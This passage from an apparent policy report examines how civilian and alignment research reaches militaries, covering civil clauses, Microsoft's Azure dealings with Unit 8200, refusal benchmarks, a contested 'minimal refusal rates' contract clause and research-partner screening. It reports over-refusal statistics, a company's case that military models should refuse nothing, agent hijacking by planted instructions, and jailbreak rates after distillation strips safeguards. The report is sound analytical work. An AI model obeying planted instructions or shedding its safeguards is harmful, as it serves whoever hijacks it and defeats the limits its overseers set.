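The wording of a civil clause also matters. Paderborn's clause commits the university "exclusively" to civilian and peaceful purposes. A replacement put to its senate for a vote in July 2026 says only that the university "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society", according to AStA Uni Paderborn's *[Info] Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), a notice from the students' union. Under the replacement, a university could sign a missile contract and argue that it had complied.

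Bremen has stronger protection because its clause has been in state law since 2015. Before that, the university's voluntary pledge had failed to prevent repeated disputes over work with arms companies. On 3 December 2026, the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they would go to court to overturn the clause. Böhm reports that Bremen's science senator, Henrike Müller of the Greens, also wants to abolish it, although Müller originally proposed putting it into law.

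Bavaria has gone furthest in the other direction. Its 2024 law promoting the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, prohibits civil clauses and directs universities to cooperate with the military. The law also let the state's science ministry oblige a university to cooperate if the Bundeswehr asked and national security required it. Bavaria's constitutional court struck down that power in March 2026, according to its press release, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). The court held that only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, so the judgment doesn't rule out a federal law granting the same power.

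The court left the ban on civil clauses in place because it found the challenge inadmissible. Only a university or similar body could have complained of interference with academic self-government, and none had joined the case. The judges added that the ban doesn't entitle the military to take anyone's results. They said it only stops universities from blocking inventors who want to offer their work to the military, and so increases individual freedom.

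### Israel's conscripts and Microsoft's cloud

In Israel, people carry much of the knowledge between the military and industry. Conscripts in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, learn to handle large amounts of data, and many later found or join technology companies. The founders of Adallom, a cloud security company that Microsoft bought in 2015, had served there. This movement is hard to regulate because it is an ordinary result of people finishing their military service.

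Unit 8200 also became a large user of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day in a separate area of Azure built for it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The Associated Press had reported wider military use, including translation of intercepted communications and support for AI systems tied to airstrikes, according to a summary by SC Media.

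Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of cloud storage in the Netherlands. But Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and Amnesty International pointed out that the company still supplied the ministry with other products.

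Microsoft could switch off the services because they ran in its own data centres, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Microsoft had difficulty seeing the misuse, because its privacy commitments kept the reviewers from looking at the customer's data. They worked from accounts, emails and other internal records instead, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not reach.

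Microsoft also withdrew access late. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands several weeks earlier, within days of the Guardian's article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not comment. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data before losing access and played down the damage, Lawfare reports. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the quick move makes their claim of a backup believable.

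Sources disagree somewhat about why Microsoft acted. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an article from the business and human rights institute IHRB, credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not criticism from staff. The timing mostly supports this, since Microsoft announced its review nine days after the Guardian's article and protesters occupied Smith's office only later that month. Still, the protests over Microsoft's Israeli contracts may have made the story harder to ignore.

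Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and periodic reviews of how those customers use its products, especially in conflict zones. It will also make sure employees understand how to handle security clearances, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*. This measure is relevant to the movement of people because an employee with a clearance may know things about a military customer that they can't tell their employer. The head of Microsoft Israel has left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. In 2025, Microsoft cut off services for one kind of use by one unit, and stricter checks on future contracts would not by themselves address the reports about airstrikes.

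### Russia's research park

In 2018 Vladimir Putin ordered the creation of Era, a military research park at Anapa on the Black Sea. Conscripts with science degrees can do their service there in "scientific companies", working on defence technology, including AI. Like Israel, Russia uses conscription to bring technical talent into the military, though Era has graduates work on research they may have begun at a civilian university. The park is evidence of the state's aims, but it doesn't show that any particular civilian method has reached Russian forces.

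European institutions have cut many of their ties with Russian scientists. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreements with Russian institutes expire in 2024, although it still works with an international institute at Dubna that limits its results to peaceful purposes. Altmann and colleagues warn that scientists shut out like this "may now be motivated to engage in military research". That could happen, but they don't identify anyone who has moved into military work. Continued collaboration could also have passed useful knowledge to Russian institutes with military ties.

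### Japan's defence research fund

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, pledged in 1950 never to take part in research for war, and issued a similar statement in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry's procurement agency set up the National Security Technology Research Promotion fund, the ministry's first direct funding of university research. The fund invites proposals and favours those likely to contribute to defence equipment, so a scientist can keep working on a civilian subject as long as the ministry sees a use for it.

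The Council responded in 2017 by reaffirming its two earlier pledges. It objected that the programme had "many problems due to these governmental interventions into research", and asked for more civilian funding that would let scientists direct their own work and publish freely. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the account of Japan for Altmann and colleagues and heads a peace organisation, says that the spirit of the pledges had survived as of 2025 despite growing government pressure. The Council's statement did not close the fund, however, so a university short of money has to weigh the statement against a grant.

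### What differs between the routes

Russia directs research most openly, and its president set up the military park. The European Union and Japan mostly offer money and wait for applicants. Bavaria tried to go beyond persuasion, but its court stopped it. Israel needs less direction over research because military service already trains many of the people its technology companies hire. A civil clause would do little about that route because it restricts a university's projects, not where its graduates work.

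Funding rules can change faster than institutions. From the 1990s Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, effectively barred government money for military research at civilian institutions. In 2018 it began allowing such funding for work that did not support offensive weapons, and it has since relaxed the rules again. Germany's research ministry said in 2020 that it supported only civilian research, but the 2025 coalition agreement changed that commitment.

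Researchers' ability to refuse military work depends on whether they refuse as individuals or through their institution. Bavarian scientists can still turn down a military project, but their university can no longer ban such projects. By contrast, the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium has reviewed its international collaborations since December 2024 and reportedly blocks those with dual-use potential if a partner is in a country it considers problematic, currently Iran, Israel or Russia. Company employees have less say. Microsoft's staff can now report concerns anonymously, but managers decide which customers to keep, and in December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

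## Judging what alignment research contributes to military systems

Alignment research, which can reach a military by the same routes as any other research, tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and avoid harm. These two aims seldom conflict in a civilian chatbot, but an officer planning an attack intends harm, so a military developer may have to choose between them. Armed forces have good reason to want methods that make a model follow instructions reliably, but less reason to want methods that limit which instructions it will follow.

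### What each method gives a military user

Training on human feedback is a large part of why chatbots follow instructions. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers people are more likely to prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so its answers score higher. The method works the same way with any raters, so a military laboratory can use intelligence officers as raters and get a model that answers the way headquarters staff want.

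A laboratory can also get the ratings from another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which in effect made Claude a reward model, and also had it write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used Claude's alignment training to help align another model to different values. DeepSeek is a commercial company, so this is not a military case.

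Models trained on human feedback learn to flatter, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that in June 2026 the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that this "sycophancy" could harm military operations. It is a particular concern for the PLA because its leaders seem to want decision-support systems partly as a check on officers whose judgement they distrust. Civilian research on reducing sycophancy would therefore help the PLA directly.

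Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain kinds of request, such as help with making explosives, is the alignment technique that most clearly limits use. Many of these refusals are mistakes from a military user's point of view, since a bomb-disposal team may need the same information as a bomber. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information", built on feedback from government customers and put through the company's usual safety tests. Anthropic had already accepted that a military model should refuse less when it later disputed two particular uses with the Pentagon, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

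Robustness to deception matters more to an army than to most civilian users, because enemies will try to mislead the army's systems. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In NIST's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA probably worries about foreign agencies using generative AI to feed its analysts convincing fakes. Robustness mostly helps users, but it can also restrict them, because a model that resists trickery is harder to trick into doing things it would otherwise refuse.

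Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help a tester find out whether a target-recognition model responds to a missile launcher or to the road it usually stands on. Knowing why a model refuses a request helps people who want to strengthen or weaken its refusals. Defence agencies fund such work themselves. DARPA began its Explainable AI programme in 2017 and announced another on robustness against deception in 2019.

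Evaluation helps armed forces choose between models. In *Trust But Verify*, Michael Perry, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, compares models for military decision support using benchmarks for ethics, truthfulness, robustness and privacy. He finds no model perfect but considers some more "mission fit" than others. Civilian researchers built many such tests to check whether a chatbot was safe for the public, and a buyer can use the same scores to pick a model for a headquarters. In *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is too narrow a standard and that the model also has to suit the people working with it.

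Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, stop or correct a model. It catches errors, and it limits use as far as the rules require. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause against directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids little that existing rules allow. OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, which it says would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons.

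Chinese military writers often treat oversight as a matter of keeping AI controllable. In March 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry said that humans must keep the leading role and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. He was answering a question about American conduct, so he was partly criticising a rival. PLA Daily has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026) thinks the newspaper may no longer be able to keep that promise, in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. The newspaper also urged the PLA to adopt AI faster after seeing its use against Iran, according to Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

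Chinese engineers give a more concrete account of control in *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support* (2026), a paper on running an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Because language models produce only probable answers and a flight deck needs certain ones, the engineers propose that separate software check the plans a model generates for moving, arming and refuelling aircraft, and that people confirm one of the plans that pass. The checks include collision detection, simulation and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a plan obeys set rules. This is close to what civilian safety researchers recommend for high-stakes systems, but here it protects the ship's own crew and aircraft.

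### How often models refuse military questions

The most detailed measurements come from EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds language models for the armed forces. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The team put them to 31 public models and three military ones, searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and used another model to classify the responses containing them as refusals, evasions or admissions of ignorance.

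| Model | Answered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open weights) | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military model built on gpt-oss-20b) | 3.0% | 96.7% |

These rates don't show how often a model would refuse in routine military work, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to trigger refusals. The method may also miss evasive responses that contain none of the listed phrases.

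The last two rows are the most useful for seeing what remains of a civilian model's behaviour after a transfer to military use. EdgeRunner's 20B model, which had been tuned for military work, refused almost exactly as often as the civilian model it was built on, so military training does not necessarily remove refusals. EdgeRunner then altered the model specifically to refuse less. Its answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, though it still refused 29 per cent of the questions, and its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent.

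FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should refuse nothing. Their measurements can't support that conclusion, because their test questions represent legitimate requests. A tester would also need to include requests that a soldier ought to decline, such as one for a plan to kill prisoners, to learn what harm zero refusals would do.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech got a very different result in *ARMOR 2025*. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement and the US military's ethics regulation, and none of the 21 models they tested refused more than about 2 per cent of them. One question asks when an attack expected to kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

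A claim that a model "refuses military questions" means little unless it specifies which questions. ARMOR's questions require a model to identify a rule, while EdgeRunner's request help with a task. Johns and colleagues also reviewed their questions to avoid violent content that might set off safety filters, and that review would itself lower the refusal rate. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, but ARMOR's testers singled it out for refusing in nine of their 12 categories.

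ARMOR is more informative about accuracy. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, averaging 95.4 per cent across the categories, and the small open-weight model Mistral 7B averaged 81.1 per cent. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. A headquarters that used such a model for legal advice would need a lawyer to check its answers. A model that picks the lawful option in a test may also still help with an unlawful order.

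### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has also sought fewer refusals. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in a heavily redacted document labelled P00003, which expands OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement. Biddle reports that OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded version of P00003 in a separate document, which it and the government signed on 6 February 2026.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to the phrase. He said the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said it appears in no current contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).

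The evidence does not fit this account well. The Intercept had asked for only final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

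This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase. The signatures are on a separate document, and a draft and a final text could both carry the number P00003. The lawyer could also have made a mistake about a large release of papers. But Bliss's denial covers only current contracts, so an earlier one may have contained the phrase. The Intercept also sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, which it disclosed in its reporting. The complete signed text of P00003 would show whether OpenAI accepted the phrase.

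The documents are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase. The phrase is vague and could refer to refusals of routine questions about classified papers, or to refusals of almost anything.

OpenAI's public position at the end of February supports its denial. The company said it would not provide "guardrails off" models and would keep control of its safety stack, which includes classifiers that check how the system is used. It also said that alignment researchers with security clearances would help improve the system, and accused other laboratories of weakening their safeguards for national security customers. But OpenAI was defending a contested deal it had just made. A developer can also keep its filters while training the model itself to refuse less, so we can't infer the refusal rate from these commitments.

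### Losing safeguards through distillation

A military can also get a model with fewer safeguards by distilling a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. According to AsiaOne, it later told Reuters that distilled models may lose them. Experiments on civilian models support the second, weaker claim.

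In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to distil larger models into small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already had safety training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks on the small Llama model succeeded 12 per cent of the time before distillation and 30 or 40 per cent afterwards, depending on the training set-up. The rate for the Qwen model stayed at about 18 per cent under one set-up and rose to 31 per cent under the other. The researchers also examined the models' internals and found that the more damaging set-up had made them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

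Distillation can make a model less safe even when the developer is trying to make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to use OpenAI's o1-mini to teach student models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini 3.1 per cent of the time. They worked on Qwen3-8B, one of the student models, 5.7 per cent of the time before the training and 8.3 per cent after it.

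Other results are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary instruction-trained ones. The distilled models leaked private information less often, in one set of attacks about 50 per cent of the time instead of 97. But they also refused 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the ordinary ones. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports a method that transfers safety behaviour from a teacher model to its students. The teacher refused nearly every request, including harmless ones, but the students became safer without becoming as cautious. Whether safeguards survive therefore depends on what the developer trains for and how.

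American and British government testers have found weak safeguards in several Chinese open-weight models. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Weak safeguards don't help settle the dispute over whether Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distillation, because a developer can choose not to train strong ones. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, although GLM-5.2 would also help develop cyber exploits.

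### Adapting a model for intelligence analysts

A hypothetical model helps analysts find mobile missile launchers along a coast. It reads satellite reports, intercepted messages and local news, then lists likely positions with a confidence level for each. An analyst reviews the list before it goes to a commander. The developers start from an open-weight chatbot and must decide what to do with its alignment training.

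| Method | What the analysts gain | What it restricts | Likely decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Clear answers with the evidence attached | Very little | Keep, with officers as raters |
| Refusal training | Little for this task | Help with weapons and targeting | Drop most of it and rewrite the rest |
| Robustness to deception | Protection against forged reports and planted instructions | Attempts to trick the model | Keep and strengthen |
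| Interpretability | A check on why the model flagged a site | Nothing by itself | Keep for testing |
| Evaluation | Known error rates | Use of a model that fails, if someone enforces the result | Keep, with military questions added |
| Human oversight | A chance to catch mistakes | Action without approval | Keep, but under military control |

The developers would need to redesign part of the human feedback. If officers reward answers that confirm what they already believe, the model will report launchers where its users expect them. The developers would have to include cases in which the evidence contradicts the rater's beliefs, and reward the model for reporting what the evidence shows.

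Refusals are the hardest to get right, because a model can decline either because a request is treated as forbidden or because it lacks the answer. These developers would want to remove many refusals of the first kind, but they still need the model to decline when it lacks the information to locate a launcher. EdgeRunner counts the two kinds separately, while ARMOR counts any response that doesn't choose one of the options as a refusal and a failure. A contract that only demanded fewer refusals could reward a supplier whose model made up positions. This is a realistic danger with distilled models. Those in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* declined only about 8 per cent of questions about events after their training data ended.

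The developers might also turn some ethical limits into military ones. Where the civilian model may refuse to discuss bombing a building at all, they could train the military version to warn that a launcher is parked beside a hospital and to list the precautions that the law of war requires. That would keep part of the refusal's original purpose, preventing harm, while allowing a use that the civilian developer had ruled out. An army with little interest in the law of war could leave out the warning without making the model worse at finding launchers.

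Civilian work on hijacking would be worth keeping in full, because an enemy could plant a message telling the model to ignore the northern bays. The developers could also copy the carrier engineers' separate checks, for example by rejecting any position that a heavy vehicle could not reach by road. Such a check would catch a false report but wouldn't show whether an attack on a real launcher was lawful.

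Once the model ran on a closed military network, its developer could no longer monitor it, and oversight would depend on the analyst. The analyst's review could become a formality if there were 200 positions to approve in an hour. Helen Toner of Georgetown University described modern warfare as depending on people behind monitors "making complicated decisions about confusing, fast-moving situations" (Emirates 24/7, *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*). Over-reliance is a particular risk with a good model, because an analyst who rarely finds a mistake will probably stop looking carefully.

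### Does alignment work help militaries or restrain them?

Critics can argue that alignment research speeds up military adoption by making models dependable enough to use. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's statement that it originally held back from classified work because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready", and that it worked hard to change that. By OpenAI's account, then, safety work removed one obstacle to a military deployment. Perry's use of safety benchmarks to choose models also supports the argument.

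But militaries have also adopted models without waiting for good alignment. Recorded Future judged that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, and NIST's tests later that year found them far easier to hijack than American ones. Poor robustness evidently didn't prevent early use, though it might still stop a commander from relying on such a model in combat. Defence agencies also fund their own reliability research, so some alignment methods would probably have appeared without civilian work. Nobody has compared similar military projects with and without civilian alignment research, so we don't know how much sooner it made these methods available.

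A second argument is that armed forces will use AI regardless, so everyone is safer if it works properly. A model that distinguishes a launcher from a school bus, or gives correct answers about the rules on detainees, could prevent deaths. ARMOR's results show room for improvement, and both American and Chinese writers want to prevent models from misleading commanders. This argument is strongest for accidents that neither side wants, such as a false warning of attack.

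The argument is weaker for ordinary targeting, where greater reliability may lead to greater use. If a better model makes half as many errors per target but the army attacks three times as many targets, the total number of errors rises by 50 per cent. Greater reliability also helps operators achieve any aim, including an unlawful one. In principle, researchers could test the argument by comparing civilian harm before and after an army improved a system, but none of the benchmarks or contracts described here provides such data.

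The remaining possibility is that military systems adopt reliability methods without the ethical limits. EdgeRunner wants no refusals, the Pentagon proposed minimal refusals, and Anthropic advertised fewer refusals for classified material. The Chinese carrier engineers borrow ideas about verification and human confirmation to arm aircraft safely. These cases come from two rival countries and several kinds of organisation, and in all of them the customer or developer wants the methods that make a system dependable.

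However, EdgeRunner's first military model kept nearly all its civilian refusals, so limits can survive a transfer until someone decides to remove them. OpenAI says it kept its own filters, and Perry gives weight to ethical alignment as well as reliability. Many of the lost refusals were poor ethical limits anyway, since they blocked medics and bomb-disposal teams along with everyone else.

On balance, the evidence weakly supports a narrower version of the third view, in which military customers push against refusals but some legal and ethical limits survive as contract terms, test questions and human approval. That evidence is mainly a disputed contract document, company statements and tests run outside military operations. No public study has compared what a civilian model refuses before and after it enters military service.

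Most alignment research is dual use in the ordinary sense, because a military can apply it. Researchers can judge a project by asking whether its results would help an operator whose aims they reject. Work on preventing sycophancy or hijacking clearly would. Refusal training would help such an operator much less, but whoever controls the model can remove it.

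## Screening a research partner, funder or supplier

A laboratory that knows its work could help a military has to decide whom to work with. Screening means finding out who a prospective partner, funder or supplier is, what it has done for a military, and what it would gain from the project. The early checks are quick and can rule out a collaboration, because some collaborations are illegal to fund with certain grants. If these checks find nothing, the laboratory still has to do the slower ones.

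### Identify the organisation and its parent

The first things to establish are the organisation's full legal name in Chinese, its registration number and the name of its parent. English names lead screeners both to flag the wrong organisations and to miss ones they should flag. For instance, the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, is easily confused with the Beijing University of Technology, which is not one of them.

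Official lists contain errors too. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) names foreign research institutions it considers a security risk in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The list misspells two of them as "Xi'an Jiatong University" and "Hangzhao Dianzi University", so a search for the correct spellings (Jiaotong and Hangzhou) finds neither. A search in Chinese finds both but would miss the Air Force Command College, because the list gives the Chinese words for "institution code" in place of its name. The list also gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University, but that name belongs to a separate university, which a careless screener could reject by mistake.

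The screener also needs the name of the laboratory, because the Section 1286 list includes some laboratories and centers without listing their universities. It names an image-processing laboratory at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and, at Tsinghua, only the Center for International Security and Strategy. For a company, the screener needs to know who ultimately benefits from its shares, because a parent can sell a subsidiary to its own executives, as iFlytek reportedly did with iFlytek Digital.

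### Check the official lists

The University of California, San Francisco, which keeps a guide to the US government's screening lists, warns its researchers that the lists rest on different laws and carry different restrictions. Three of them matter most when screening Chinese AI partners.

| List | Who is on it | Direct legal effect | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Foreign companies, universities and institutes | Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items | Joint work that involves no controlled items or technology |
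| Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | 188 "Chinese military companies" | None beyond publication, but other laws restrict federal business with them | Universities, and companies that do not operate in the United States |
| Section 1286 list (Pentagon) | 130 research institutions, mostly in China, Russia and Iran | No Pentagon money for fundamental research with them | Ordinary commercial companies, and many universities with PLA contracts |

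A listing on the US Entity List does not alone stop anyone from writing a joint paper with the listed entity, though the list is often mistaken for a ban on collaboration. Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) makes this point in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, noting that US export rules do not cover published fundamental research. Hu is arguing against American policy, but the narrow legal point is sound. Listings now have more practical effect because funding agencies attach their own bans to the list.

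The Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies more recently, adding 65 entities in June 2026, according to Cross in *US Department of War expands Section 1260H list*. To qualify, a company must do commercial business, operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and either have ties to certain Chinese state or military bodies or contribute to military-civil fusion. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for each company, which vary a lot. The drone maker Chengdu JOUAV, which won 12 contracts in the Georgetown data, is listed partly for a direct affiliation with the PLA. JA Solar is listed only because the government had named it a "Little Giant" and a "Single Champion", industrial policy awards for promising or leading manufacturers. Tencent's entry is one sentence, which states that it is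 "indirectly affiliated with the PLA" and gives no evidence.

A screener has to respect the legal consequences of every listing, but shouldn't treat all listings as equally strong evidence of military work. Absence from one list also doesn't clear a company. The June notice, for example, does not name iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019.

Section 1260H itself only requires the Pentagon to publish the names, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Other laws impose the penalties. B2B News' *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies, and that limits on buying their goods through third parties start in June 2027. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) adds that a listing can trigger separate limits on federal biotechnology funding.

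The list can also change quickly. The Pentagon published a similar version in February 2026 and withdrew it at once without explanation. That version appeared to drop two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which were back on the list in June. Anyone relying on a search should therefore save the version they searched and the date.

### Check the funder's rules

The strictest limits on American researchers now come with grant money. The Pentagon's security reviews of research proposals used four lists of organisations in 2025 and 13 in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The Department of War's guide for grant officers (2026) prohibits university research "in collaboration with, or using equipment from" any organisation on these lists, and the ban also covers the organisation's employees. The robot maker Unitree is on one of them,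 the Section 1260H list, so a robotics group can't use Unitree's robot dogs in fundamental research paid for by the Pentagon.

The same guide is more lenient about past contact. If a professor wrote a paper three years ago with someone at a listed university, the Pentagon requires steps to reduce the risk but should not reject the proposal for that reason alone. If the professor names the same person as a collaborator on the new project, the ban applies. A senior Pentagon official can waive the statutory ban on work with Section 1286 institutions when national security justifies it.

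The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, announced plans for a similar ban in its letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The ban was for the fiscal year that began in October. Senior staff on a grant also could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its research money, and they and their university would have to certify compliance. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists in the letter. The NSF had begun applying the restrictions in some reviews before the formal start, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page. Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* warns that a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims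 Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.

Other agencies are less clear. Parts of the National Institutes of Health have privately told grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even when all the work took place in the United States, according to a Science report excerpted in SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a House bill introduced in May 2026, would extend the ban on listed partners to all federally funded research.

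Britain relies more on case-by-case decisions. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign postgraduates and researchers need government clearance to work in sensitive subjects, including AI, though citizens of some allied countries are exempt. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block technology deals as well as company takeovers. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Beijing company, because they considered the technology dual use. A government team advises universities on ordinary collaborations, but the university usually decides whether to go ahead.

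This approach needs officials who can answer quickly. In November 2026, Members of Parliament said a better-resourced system would let universities form lucrative links with China without compromising security (Times Higher Education, *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’*, 2026). British screeners should also look for alerts from the security services, which sometimes name organisations. In September, the services publicly linked the China General Technology Research Institution to espionage (Wonkhe, *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration*, 2026).

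### Search beyond the official lists

In September 2025, McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown wrote that the "vast majority" of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were under no US sanctions. The Pentagon has since listed more universities, but official lists still have many gaps. The current Section 1286 list, for example, omits East China Normal, Nankai, Beijing Jiao Tong and the Beijing University of Technology, which won 18 AI-related military contracts between them.

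The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's China Defence Universities Tracker is a useful next step. It rates the risk of more than 150 Chinese institutions from low to very high. It has no legal force, but it covers many civilian universities that a screener might not suspect. McFaul and colleagues compared it with the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts in their data. The tracker rated 29 of them high or very high, including 21 civilian universities. It rated another 14 medium or low and omitted eight. A university that turned away only partners rated high or very high would therefore have accepted 22 of the 51, or 43 per cent.

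The tracker's age partly explains that figure, since the institute launched it in 2019 and the contracts date from 2023 and 2024. The institute announced an update in August 2025. A medium rating may also be fair for a large university with a few military contracts. Even so, a low rating can't replace a search of PLA award notices for the Chinese names of the university, the laboratory and the lead researcher.

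The next step is to check the researcher's recent papers for co-authors at PLA academies, acknowledgements of defence funding, and shared posts at a military laboratory. For a funder, the equivalent step is to check where its money comes from. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reports that American universities accepted millions from organisations on government watch lists, so a donation needs the same checks as a joint project.

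US congressional investigators have checked co-authorship on a large scale. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), the House Select Committee on China and the House education committee counted nearly 9,000 papers, published over about a decade, that had funding from the Pentagon or US intelligence agencies and co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon-funded papers had co-authors in China's defence research and industrial base. A follow-up, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), found about 1,400 Pentagon-supported papers with Chinese partners published between June 2023 and June 2025. More than half involved organisations tied to China's defence sector. The papers acknowledged some 700 grants worth over $2.5 billion.

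Both counts depend on matching the funding acknowledgements in papers with the authors' affiliations. This is a good way to find collaborations that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure how much technology reached the PLA. The $2.5 billion is the full value of the grants, many of which would also have paid for work with no Chinese partner. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that the Chinese co-author received any of the money. Since the papers were public, the PLA could have read them without a collaboration. A collaboration adds what isn't published, such as working code, failed experiments and months of contact between the researchers.

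Even so, McFaul and colleagues say that after the 2024 report, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

### Examine the project

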